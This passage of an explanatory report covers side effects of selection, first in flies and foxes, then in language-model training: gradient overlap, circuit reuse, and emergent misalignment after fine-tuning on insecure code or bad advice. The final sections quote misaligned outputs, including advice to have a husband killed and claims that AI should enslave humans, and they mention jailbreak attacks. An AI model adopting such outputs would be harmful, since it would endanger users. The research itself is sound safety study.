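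Molina-Gil and colleagues then looked for the switch that turns *engrailed* on around the spiracle. They attached pieces of DNA from around the gene to a marker gene and found that a piece of 439 DNA letters turned the marker on there. The switch responds to regulators of the spiracle network, including Abdominal-B, which identifies the rear segments of the body. When the researchers altered the two sites where Abdominal-B attaches, the switch stopped working in the spiracle.

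Then they deleted a stretch of DNA containing the switch from the fly's own genome. This is the deletion that left the breathing organ normal but made the males sterile. The deletion removed Engrailed from the front part of the segment, so the organ did not need the ring that had seemed so well suited to building it.

The males' genitals looked normal, so Molina-Gil and colleagues labelled the tails of the sperm to see where the process failed. The sperm grew and separated from one another as usual, but none left the testis. In a normal fly, sperm develop in bundles of 64, and a specialised cell grips the heads of each bundle until the sperm are ready to leave. The deleted switch is active in this cell. Several other genes of the spiracle network are also active there, and at least three of them use the same switches as in the spiracle.

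Molina-Gil and colleagues therefore propose that selection favoured Engrailed for its role in releasing sperm, and that it also appeared around the spiracle because the two organs share a network. They suggest that selection did not remove it there because it did no harm. This is a case of interlocking. Their experiment is strong evidence that Engrailed is needed in the testis but not in the front of the spiracle segment, at least for the anatomy they examined. The history is less certain because *D. virilis* has Engrailed in both places and the hoverfly has it in neither, so comparing them does not show where it appeared first.

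Interlocking is also incomplete, because a change to the shared switch can affect one organ or both, depending on which part it alters. The testis cells do not make Abdominal-B, and altering the switch's two binding sites for that protein had no effect in those cells. A mutation in those sites could therefore remove Engrailed from the front of the spiracle segment and leave the males fertile.

Molina-Gil and colleagues draw two conclusions about evolution. A co-opted network should acquire new features more slowly, because selection will reject a change that harms any organ that uses the network. A change that does succeed can leave a gene active in places where the gene has no function but might later acquire one. The result also shows that gene activity alone can be a misleading measure of side effects. A biologist who had recorded only gene activity would have found a clear side effect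 in the spiracle, although the organ itself had not changed.

### Belyaev's foxes

The most famous experiment on side effects began with selection on a single behaviour. Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia in the 1950s, and Lyudmila Trut worked with him. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023) describes how the researchers put a gloved hand into each cage and recorded how fearful or aggressive the fox was. They bred one line from the tamest foxes, another from the most aggressive, and a third without selection for comparison.

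The tame line of foxes became much tamer, and the difference was inherited. *Fear and Foxes* (Simpson, 2020) reports that when researchers swapped pups between tame and aggressive mothers, the pups behaved like their genetic parents. Within six generations, some of the tame foxes also had white spots, floppy ears or curly tails. The tame line developed shorter jaws, lower levels of stress hormones and a different breeding season as well.

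Darwin noticed that many domestic animals differ from their wild relatives in similar ways, a pattern now called the domestication syndrome. In 2014, Adam Wilkins and colleagues proposed that these traits all stem from changes in the neural crest. This is a group of cells in the early embryo that travel through the body and form pigment cells, parts of the face, ear cartilage and parts of the adrenal glands, which release stress hormones. Selection for tameness might favour animals with fewer or slower neural crest cells, because their adrenal glands would produce a weaker stress response. White patches, short faces and floppy ears would follow as side effects.

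Critics have attacked every step of this account. Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that Belyaev's foxes came from fur farms, not the wild. Some of their ancestors were from Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had already bred foxes for their fur and ability to reproduce in captivity. Several of the supposed side effects predated the experiment. The experiment also began with few foxes, and traits can become common in a small population by chance. Lord and colleagues then reviewed other domestic animals and found no species that met their criteria for the syndrome.

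In *The domestication of the larynx*, Lesch and Fitch (2024) reply that the experiment compared the tame foxes with unselected foxes from the same founding population, so a history on fur farms cannot by itself explain why the two lines came to differ. They also say that researchers later repeated the experiment with wild-caught rats and again saw changes they had not selected for. This answers the fur-farm objection well, but the changes Lesch and Fitch list for the rats are in behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry, not in ears, tails or faces. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder adds that signs of the syndrome in farmed foxes can hardly be evidence that there is no syndrome. Other defenders argue that Lord and colleagues defined the syndrome too narrowly, since they counted a trait only if it was a genetic by-product of selection for tameness.

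Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, accept a few common changes in behaviour, body size, brain size and colour, but not floppy ears or curly tails, which many domestic species lack. They also argue that two traits can change together without any gene that affects both. If a gene for tameness lies next to a gene for coat colour on a chromosome, animals tend to inherit the two together, so selection for tameness can also change coat colour. In crosses between wild and domestic chickens, the same stretches of DNA at first seemed to affect several domestication traits. Further generations of breeding shuffled the chromosomes and showed that these stretches contained separate genes lying close together. The unselected line of foxes does not rule out this explanation.

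Some genetic evidence supports the neural crest hypothesis. Rubio and Summers (2022), in *Neural crest cell genes and the domestication syndrome*, compared 15 domesticated mammals (counting the bonobo, which some researchers think domesticated itself) with wild relatives. Ten of 11 neural crest genes showed more signs of positive selection in the domesticated animals, compared with three of 11 control genes. But they chose the control genes informally, by searching a database for the word "metabolism". Johnsson and colleagues had already objected to this type of evidence in 2021, because selection might have favoured neural crest genes for their many other functions. The hypothesis needs a genetic variant that makes animals tamer and also changes their ears or coat through the neural crest, and Johnsson and colleagues knew of no direct evidence for one.

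Gleeson and Wilson accept that the syndrome exists but think it needs no shared mechanism. Domestication changes the conditions of reproduction in similar ways for many species. Males no longer have to fight each other for mates, females no longer choose among males, food and predators change, and mothers are under more stress. Similar pressures on the same set of traits would produce similar animals, even if different genes controlled each trait. Lesch and Fitch reply that selection for tameness might itself cause the changes in reproduction. They propose a test based on the larynx, whose largest cartilage comes almost entirely from the neural crest. The neural crest hypothesis therefore predicts that this cartilage will differ in shape between tame and unselected foxes. Lesch and Fitch argue that the rival hypotheses do not predict this difference.

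The foxes are good evidence that selecting for one behaviour can be followed by changes in other traits, but they do little to explain why. A shared gene, neighbouring genes and simultaneous selection on several traits can all produce the same pattern, and an observer who sees only the resulting animals cannot distinguish between these causes.

### Calculating a side effect

Breeders can predict a side effect without knowing its cause if they have measured how the traits vary together. The multivariate breeder's equation is

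Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. The list β describes selection, and each entry measures how strongly reproductive success rises with one trait when the others stay the same. The table G describes inherited variation, with the genetic variance of each trait on the diagonal and the genetic covariance of each pair of traits elsewhere. A covariance is positive if animals with genes for more of one trait also tend to have genes for more of the other.

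Suppose that G has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 everywhere else, and that selection favours only the first of two traits, so β = (0.5, 0). Then

Δz₁ = 1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.5

Δz₂ = 0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.3

The second trait changes by 0.3 even though it is not selected for. If the first trait were tameness and the second the size of white patches, a breeder who selected only for tameness would also get foxes with larger patches.

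The covariance can come from pleiotropy or from neighbouring genes, but the part due to neighbouring genes fades as chromosomes are shuffled, as in the chickens. If the genes are independent and their effects add up, the covariance of two traits is a sum over all the genes. Each gene contributes its effect on the first trait times its effect on the second, times a measure of how much it varies in the population. Genes that push both traits the same way add to the sum and genes that push them in opposite ways subtract from it, so the sum can be zero even if every gene affects both traits.

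Gradient training, the method that adjusts a language model's parameters, follows a similar equation for small steps. The side-by-side derivation is this report's own. Let s be a list of scores for a model's behaviours, such as the log probability that it writes insecure code and the log probability that it gives a certain piece of harmful advice. Let J, the Jacobian, be a table with one row for each score and one column for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes as the parameter increases, so each row is the gradient of one score. Let β be a list of how strongly training rewards each score.

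The derivation takes two steps. Training moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the rewarded scores, so the parameters change by ηJᵀβ, where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. For a small step, the scores change by J times the change in the parameters. Together these give

Δs = ηJJᵀβ

In training, the table ηJJᵀ takes the place of G, and a parameter's effect on a score corresponds to a gene's effect on a trait. Each entry of JJᵀ is the dot product of two gradients, found by multiplying them parameter by parameter and adding the results. Unlike evolution, which needs variation among many individuals, training changes a single model directly.

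In an example model with two parameters, the gradient of the trained score is (2, 0.5) and the gradient of an untrained score is (1, 2). The step size is 0.1, and β = (1, 0). Training changes the parameters by 0.1 × (2, 0.5) = (0.2, 0.05). The trained score rises by 2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425. The untrained score rises by 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.3, the same amount as the unselected trait in the breeding example.

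If the gradient of the untrained score were instead (−1, 4), the parameters would change exactly as before, but the untrained score would change by −1 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.05 = 0. Both behaviours would still depend on both parameters, and the untrained one would be even more sensitive to them, yet training would have no side effect on it. With a gradient of (−1, 2), the untrained score would fall by 0.1. Predicting a side effect therefore requires knowing the size and sign of each part's influence on each behaviour, as well as which parts the behaviours share.

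Both tables are symmetric, so the entry for the first trait's effect on the second equals the entry for the reverse. In the first example, rewarding only the second score, with the same strength, would raise the first by 0.3. This symmetry requires equal rewards and does not hold for equal changes in the trained score. Raising the first score by one unit would raise the second by about 0.71, while raising the second by one unit would raise the first by 0.6. Researchers can test the predicted symmetry by training each of two traits in turn, and some have measured how symmetric the spillover is.

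The equation for training is accurate only for small steps, while fine-tuning takes many steps and can change the parameters a lot. It also assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use optimisers that rescale each parameter's step according to its past gradients, so two parameters with equal gradients may move by different amounts. The rescaling also depends on which behaviour the developer trained, which can break the symmetry. One experiment described later measured the effect of an optimiser's actual first step. J also changes as the parameters change, just as G changes when selection makes some genes more common, so two gradients that are unrelated at the start of training may overlap by the end.

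### Gradient overlap between insecure code and harmful answers

If this equation explains why training on insecure code produces harmful advice, the gradients of the two should overlap. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for this overlap. They used the 6,000 insecure code examples of Betley and colleagues and 6,000 similar secure examples, which do not cause broad misalignment. They also took two models, one Qwen and one Mistral, that other researchers had fine-tuned on the insecure code. They asked these models questions unrelated to code and kept the clearly misaligned answers.

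For every code example and every harmful answer, they calculated the gradient that training on it would produce. A full gradient has billions of entries, so they used only the part from the last four blocks of layers and compressed it with a method that roughly preserves dot products. They then scored each code example by the average similarity between its gradient and those of the harmful answers. In effect, the score estimates the entry of JJᵀ that connects the code example with the harmful answers.

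A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in the fine-tuned Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in the fine-tuned Qwen model. If the gradients contained no relevant information, this would happen half the time. So insecure code pushes the parameters in a direction more like that of the harmful answers than secure code does, clearly in Mistral and weakly in Qwen, although the code and the harmful answers have almost no text in common.

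In the original models, however, before any training on insecure code, the figure was 55.2% for Qwen and 43.1% for Mistral, and Mistral's figure is slightly worse than guessing. A developer who had used this method on the original Mistral model would have had no warning. The overlap may have been in layers that the method ignored, or it may have been lost in the compression. But the result also fits the last limit of the equation, that J changes during training. In that case, the gradients came to overlap only as the model became misaligned, so the overlap cannot explain how the misalignment started.

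The overlap also depended on which model wrote the harmful answers. The fine-tuned Mistral model still separated secure from insecure code well (83.2%) when Qwen wrote the answers, but the fine-tuned Qwen model fell to 24.7% with Mistral's answers. At 24.7%, secure code usually looked closer to the harmful answers than insecure code did. A general connection between insecure code and harmful advice should not reverse when another model writes the advice.

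Gradients from a model without any such fine-tuning were useful for another task. Ordinary fine-tuning data can make a model easier to manipulate into answering harmful requests, even when no example looks harmful. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model to compare the gradients of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, with those of a collection of unsafe answers, and removed the 20% that were most similar. They then trained three other models (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) on the remaining examples and attacked each one by adding a string of text optimised to make it comply. Training on the filtered data instead of the full dataset lowered the attack's success rate from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing the examples that a language model had rated least safe made little difference.

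This is stronger evidence than the comparison of code examples, because the researchers changed the training data and observed the result. It shows that gradients measured beforehand, even in a different model, can help identify data with an unwanted side effect. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the connection between insecure code and unrelated harm is less direct, and so depends more on the model and how far its training has gone.

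## Shared and repurposed circuits in neural networks

Comparing gradients can show that two behaviours depend on the same parameters. It does not show which mechanism those parameters implement, or whether training changed what the mechanism does. When researchers write that a model "reuses" something, they may mean any of three relations, and each needs its own evidence:

- Reuse: one component does the same job in several tasks. This is a fact about a single model, so it needs no comparison before and after training. Removing the component should damage both tasks more than it damages unrelated ones, and the component should have the same effect in both.
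- Recruitment: training makes a model rely more on an existing mechanism whose effect stays the same. Steering with the mechanism should produce the same behaviour before and after training, and the trained model should use it more.
- Repurposing: training gives an existing representation an effect it did not have before. The representation should be present before training, but steering along it should produce the new behaviour only afterwards. This is the closest counterpart of exaptation.

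If fine-tuning will recruit an existing mechanism, a developer can predict the side effects by steering the original model to see what the mechanism does. This test doesn't work when fine-tuning will repurpose a representation, because the new effect does not exist before fine-tuning.

### Two tasks in GPT-2 Medium

A well-known case of reuse comes from GPT-2 Medium, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave it two tasks that look unrelated. In the indirect-object task, the text mentions Matthew and Robert, then begins a sentence in which Robert gives a ring to someone. The model should continue with "Matthew". In the coloured-objects task, the text lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model should give the colour of the pencil.

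To find the attention heads involved, the researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts with different answers. They replaced one head's output on the first prompt with its output on the second and measured how much the model's preference between the answers changed. They started with the heads that affect the answer directly and worked backwards to the heads that affect those.

In the indirect-object task, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then reduce the attention that later heads, called mover heads, give to "Robert". The mover heads copy the name they attend to most, which is now "Matthew". Another head, the negative mover, directly lowers the probability of "Robert". In the coloured-objects task, heads again detect a repeated word ("pencil"), and mover heads again copy the answer. Between these two steps, however, content gatherer heads pass on which object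 the question is about, so the repetition directs the mover heads towards the right word rather than away from the wrong one.

Of the 32 heads that matter most in either task, 25 (78%) matter in both. Of the other seven, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover matter only in the names task, and three content gatherers matter only in the colours task.

Shared heads could still do different jobs in the two tasks, so Merullo and colleagues also intervened on the heads. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they attended to the right colour as well as the wrong ones, so they gave no useful signal. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. Changing the inhibition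 heads alone raised it to 81.5%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the account of the indirect-object task.

The researchers had to know which colours were wrong, so 93.7% does not measure what the model can do by itself. But the result is good evidence that the inhibition and mover heads interact in the same way on a very different kind of text.

### What overlap between circuits shows

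The 25 shared heads might matter for almost any task, though Merullo and colleagues mention one counterexample, a number-comparison circuit in the smaller GPT-2 that has almost nothing in common with the indirect-object circuit. Li and Subramani tested this possibility more widely, using six tasks and five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

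For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every attention head and MLP block contributed to the correct answer, and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the components that made the top 10% in at least half of its examples. They made the estimates with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both approximate the effect of replacing a component's activation without running the model separately for each component.

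Within a single task, the same components recurred across examples. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components that mattered for an individual example under EAP-IG, and 78.4% under RelP. When Li and Subramani counted only components that appeared in every example, the average under EAP-IG fell to 38.5%. Single neurons recurred far less, with median coverage of about 4% under both methods and practically zero when a neuron had to appear in at least 85% of examples.

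Recurring components are not always needed. In the true-or-false task, removing them hurt performance only slightly more than removing a matched random set of components.

These figures compare examples of the same task. To compare different tasks, Li and Subramani used the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share nothing. The 25 heads out of 32 in GPT-2 Medium correspond to 0.78. For pairs of different tasks, the average under EAP-IG was 0.56, and even the circuits for addition and science questions shared many components. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Under RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

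The circuits overlap mainly because they contain many of the same MLP blocks, which probably perform general functions that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and the other three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text. Circuits made of single neurons were much more task-specific. They barely overlapped, except for those from the two sets of science questions, and under EAP-IG, removing a task's own neurons reduced performance by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons.

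The choice of method can affect which circuit is found more than the choice of task does. Circuits found with EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits found with EAP-IG for two different tasks.

A high overlap is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The GPT-2 Medium study is less exposed to this problem than most because it compared only attention heads and then used an intervention to test a specific prediction about what they do. Without that intervention, the 78% overlap would be little evidence of a shared mechanism.

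Low overlap is weak evidence against a shared mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found average Jaccard indices of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits for subject-verb agreement differed in structure depending on the inputs used to find them, but each worked almost as well on the other inputs. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) found a similar pattern across tasks in a Qwen model, using cyclic lists such as months, weekdays and musical notes. The circuits for these lists overlapped little, but activations from one could partly restore the model's performance on another.

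A more direct test is to see whether one task's circuit can perform another task. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) defines this as functional overlap. To measure it, the researchers run the model on a prompt from task A, replace all activity outside task B's circuit with activity from a corrupted prompt, and check how much of the model's normal behaviour on task A remains. Such tests tend to find that circuits are shared to varying degrees. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), circuits for one relation between words worked better on closely related relations than on distant ones, but much of the effect came from a core set of heads shared by all the relations.

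To predict the side effects of training, a developer needs to know whether training on one task affects others that rely on the same components. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering or translation. Sharing important components did not help one task benefit from training on a different kind of task, and when the overlap was high, training on one could make performance on the other worse. This would be expected if training adjusts a shared component to suit only one of its uses. But three kinds of task are too few to separate the effect of shared components from that of other similarities between tasks. The layers that changed most during fine-tuning were generally not the ones with the most important components, so where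 training changed a model may be a poor guide to which behaviours it affected.

### A direction for backtracking

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Sometimes they abandon an approach partway, often with the word "Wait", and try another, which researchers call backtracking. DeepSeek made one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by distillation, which here means fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Llama-3.1-8B is a base model, meaning it has had only pretraining. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the distilled model's backtracking depends on something Llama already had.

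They collected 300 pieces of reasoning by the distilled model and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They ran this text through both models and recorded the activations at layer 10 of 32, about 8 to 13 tokens before each change of approach. This is usually near the start of the preceding sentence, well before any "Wait". For each model, they then calculated

v = (average activation shortly before backtracking) − (average activation overall)

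The two models' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the models probably represent much the same thing at these points.

Steering the distilled model with Llama's direction made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and about as often as steering it with its own direction did. But neither direction made Llama backtrack.

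Ward and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. The first was that any disturbance causes backtracking. Random noise, the average activation, and directions for other steps such as deduction all had much weaker effects, although noise did have some. The second was that the direction simply makes the word "wait" more probable. When they converted Llama's layer-10 direction straight into token scores, it did not favour "wait" or "but".

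This is the pattern expected from repurposing, because the representation exists before fine-tuning but causes backtracking only afterwards. However, the direction is only part of the mechanism. It is active in much of the distilled model's text, and the model sometimes backtracks without it or fails to backtrack when it is present.

Nobody knows what the direction represents in Llama, so it is unclear how much of its effect in the fine-tuned model is new. Ward and colleagues suspect that it represents something more abstract than backtracking, and that the two models use it differently. If it represents doubt about the previous step, for example, Llama might already respond to doubt in a way that counting "wait" and "hmm" would miss, and fine-tuning would have added only the link from doubt to a fresh attempt.

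The text also came from the distilled model. The experiment shows that Llama forms this representation when it reads such reasoning, but does not show whether it would when writing its own. The experiment covers only one pair of models, so Ward and colleagues present it as proof that such a representation can exist.

### Does reasoning training mostly redeploy old abilities?

Some evidence from tasks other than reasoning favours the view that training recruits existing mechanisms. Li, Sen and colleagues cite a 2024 study of entity tracking, the task of keeping track of facts about several things in a text. Fine-tuning strengthened the model's existing mechanism for this rather than building a new one. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studied how a number in the prompt biases a model's answer. Circuits found in either the base model or its instruction-tuned version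 worked far better than random circuits in the other, but they did not always transfer cleanly.

For reasoning, the answer seems to depend on the training method. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built hybrids of nine base models and their reasoning versions. The base model writes the text. Whenever the two models predict different next tokens, a classifier uses the reasoning model's activations to choose among 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. The hybrid then adds a direction for that step to the base model's activations. If the base model can already perform the steps and lacks only the ability to choose when to use them, the hybrid should do nearly as well as the reasoning model.

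For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics accuracy between the base and reasoning models, while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. On one set of school-level problems, the largest base model solved 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. When the researchers replaced the directions with random ones in two of these pairs, the hybrids did worse than the base models. For four distilled models, the hybrids closed only 11% of the gap on average. For the Llama pair from the backtracking study, they closed essentially none of it.

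Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones or changes existing ones. This fits the backtracking result, where a direction already in Llama had its effect only after distillation had changed something else. The researchers acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also mean they failed to find the right directions. The larger distilled models did somewhat better, perhaps because their base models had already learned more.

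A simpler experiment supports the conclusion about reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a Qwen base model solve 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Wherever its first choice of token differed from that of the model trained with reinforcement learning, they substituted the trained model's choice. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised the share of correct answers from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, was enough to raise the share to 13.2%. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train only a few steering vectors, leaving the base model's weights unchanged. These vectors produced a large part of the improvement that comes from training the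 whole model.

The base model evidently can carry out most of the steps in these solutions. But the remaining 4% of tokens may contain the difficult decisions, and knowing when to check a result or change approach is arguably a new ability.

Another test gives the base and trained models many attempts at each problem. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), if the trained model does better with one attempt but not with hundreds, training has mainly raised the probability of solutions the base model could already find. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models caught up when given more attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning might not add new solutions, since it has nothing to reinforce on problems the model never solves. But the curriculum paper argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can take a model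 past this limit, so the pattern need not hold for all reinforcement learning.

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) argue that training also adds something new. They compared circuits before and after training and found that distillation and supervised fine-tuning brought many more attention heads into use. About two-thirds of the heads in the base model's circuit remained active after distillation. Reinforcement learning made fewer changes, and many of the heads it brought into use later dropped out. Training does not add heads, so the newly active ones already existed in the base model, and the comparison alone cannot show whether training gave them new functions.

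The ablations give limited support. Disabling some of the newly active heads in a small distilled model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In a larger distilled model, disabling such heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The effect was clearer in a model Park and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, where disabling about ten of these heads sharply reduced every score.

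There is good evidence that reinforcement learning recruits existing mechanisms, but much weaker evidence that distillation does. Training on insecure code resembles distillation in that the model learns from answers it did not write. The reinforcement learning results therefore cannot establish whether training on insecure code recruits an existing mechanism, such as one that represents what kind of character is speaking.

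### From addition to subtraction

Language models are so complicated that researchers rarely know what a mechanism did before training. Small networks that learn arithmetic avoid this problem. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add two numbers from 0 to 30 and give the remainder after division by 31, so 20 + 15 gives 4. Such a network represents each number a as an angle, 2πka/31, for a few whole numbers k. It then combines the angles. For two angles x and y, the standard formulas are

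cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

cos(x − y) = cos x cos y + sin x sin y

Subtraction needs the same components as addition, with one sign changed, so a network that can add should have a head start in learning to subtract.

Sager and colleagues compared two kinds of network that add in this way. Ordinary training produces a concentrated circuit. Some neurons receive only a weak learning signal, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights, leaves them with almost no influence. The researchers measured this with an effective number of neurons, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is the size of each neuron's outgoing weights. It equals the actual number of neurons if all have outgoing weights of equal size. The first hidden layer had 256 neurons but an effective number of only 154, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. Giving every neuron a learning signal of equal size produced what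 the researchers call a distributed circuit, with an effective number of 254. Test accuracy was 99.8% for the concentrated circuit and 97.6% for the distributed one.

They then trained both networks on a new operation and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) until test accuracy reached 90%:

| Starting point | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated addition circuit | 640 | 1,800 |
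| Distributed addition circuit | 1,540 | 1,940 |
| New network | 1,410 | 1,200 |

The concentrated circuit learned subtraction about 2.4 times as fast as the distributed one. The distributed circuit did no better than a new network, even though it represented numbers by the same kind of angles as the concentrated circuit.

The nearly unused neurons account for about two-thirds of the difference. When Sager and colleagues removed them from the concentrated network, its accuracy on addition did not change, but learning subtraction took 1,204 epochs instead of 652. The distributed network needed 1,480 in the same comparison. Gene duplication is a rough parallel, since it also provides spare parts.

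The benefit also depended on the new task. Multiplication does not use the same angles, and both addition networks learned it more slowly than a new network did. Other tasks needed only a different final step, such as adding 7 to every answer. Networks with either kind of circuit learned these 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than a new network did, and neither kind was consistently faster.

Two networks can use the same procedure and still adapt differently to a new task, because one has spare capacity and the other has to change neurons already in use. This difference matters for side effects, but the epoch counts measure only how quickly the networks learned the new operation, not how well they could still add. It is also unclear how much spare capacity language models have. Sager and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters and found that 24% of its MLP neurons were nearly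 unused with one common form of weight decay, but only 0.9% with AdamW, the optimiser that developers more often choose for large language models.

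## Emergent misalignment: what spreads and how often

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples. GPT-4o, for example, began to recommend taking expired pills after training on insecure code. The connection between the two is less obvious than that between addition and subtraction, where a network that can add has a clear head start on subtracting. Any explanation of emergent misalignment must account for which training data cause it, how often it appears and how far it spreads, and some of these facts are still in dispute.

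### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues released their first results in February 2025 and published an extended version in *Nature* in January 2026. Their main test consists of eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned GPT-4o suggested having a husband killed after a user complained about him, and wrote that AI should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts about AI. Some other answers praised Nazi ideology.

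The 20% rate comes from these eight questions, which the researchers had selected. On 48 other questions, which they fixed before running the test, the rate was about 6%. The effect therefore extends beyond the original eight questions, but its rate depends heavily on the question.

Betley and colleagues scored each answer by averaging all the numbers that the judge, GPT-4o, might have written, weighted by the probability it gave each one, rather than using only the number it wrote. They then applied cut-offs of 30 for alignment and 50 for coherence, which Domingues and colleagues later adopted. The journal's peer review file for Betley's *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* describes a check on this method. The researchers instructed another model either to be evil or to be helpful and honest, and the judge's scores clearly separated the two.

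The effect was almost absent in GPT-4o-mini and very weak in GPT-3.5, but it reached about 50% in GPT-4.1. This is why the researchers call it "emergent", a word used in language-model research for abilities found only in larger models. One referee objected to the term, which has a different meaning in the study of complex systems.

### What the controls rule out

The most informative control uses the same insecure code but changes the requests so that the user explicitly asks for code with security holes, for example to teach a class. GPT-4o did not become broadly misaligned after training on these examples, so neither the code nor any sinister vocabulary in it can be a sufficient cause. In the original data, users who want ordinary help receive code that could harm them, with no warning, whereas users in the control receive what they asked for. Betley and colleagues infer that the model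 responds to the intent that the examples imply.

The referee proposed a simpler explanation, that the educational requests provide a strong harmless context, so the model need not perceive any deception. The control does not distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict the same result. Betley replied that later work had found internal features for toxic and sarcastic characters behind the effect, but that is different evidence and has to be judged separately.

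Two other controls rule out simpler causes. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code in general does not explain it. Models given "jailbreak" fine-tuning, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, did comply but did not become broadly misaligned, whereas the models trained on insecure code usually still refused harmful requests. A loss of refusals therefore does not explain the effect, and it would not explain why a model would suggest a hitman to someone who only complained about a marriage. The referee had considered the finding unsurprising because earlier work had shown that a single direction controls refusal in many models, so narrow training might simply switch refusal off.

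Betley and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on the safety training that commercial models receive after pretraining. They fine-tuned a Qwen base model, which had not received this training, on the insecure code. The model then answered every question with code, so they placed each question inside a small web application for it to complete. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate, unlike a base model trained on secure code. The exact rate means little, because code that displays the message "join my cult" can count as both insecure code and misalignment. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by raising the coherence threshold to 95 and inspecting the remaining answers. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that safety training is necessary for the effect.

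The format of the question also matters, and harmful behaviour seems to spread to new topics more easily than to new formats. Asking for answers as Python code raised the misalignment rate in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. The researchers saw the same pattern with a dataset of number lists. They instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue lists of numbers, and then removed the instruction from the 14,927 resulting examples. Numbers such as 666 and 911 appeared often. A model trained on these lists gave the most misaligned answers when the question began with a list of numbers and asked for a list of words. Training on lists that GPT-4o had written without the instruction had practically no effect.

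### Bad advice as training data

Some other narrow datasets trigger emergent misalignment more strongly than insecure code does. In 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. The sports data includes advice to a kayaker that a helmet and life jacket "aren't strictly necessary". According to Betley, the financial and sports data each produced misalignment rates close to 40% in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

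James Chua and colleagues used subtly harmful advice in three fields. Betley gives these rates for the models they trained:

| Training data | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 18% | 48% |
| Legal advice | 5% | 40% |
| Security advice | 14% | 51% |
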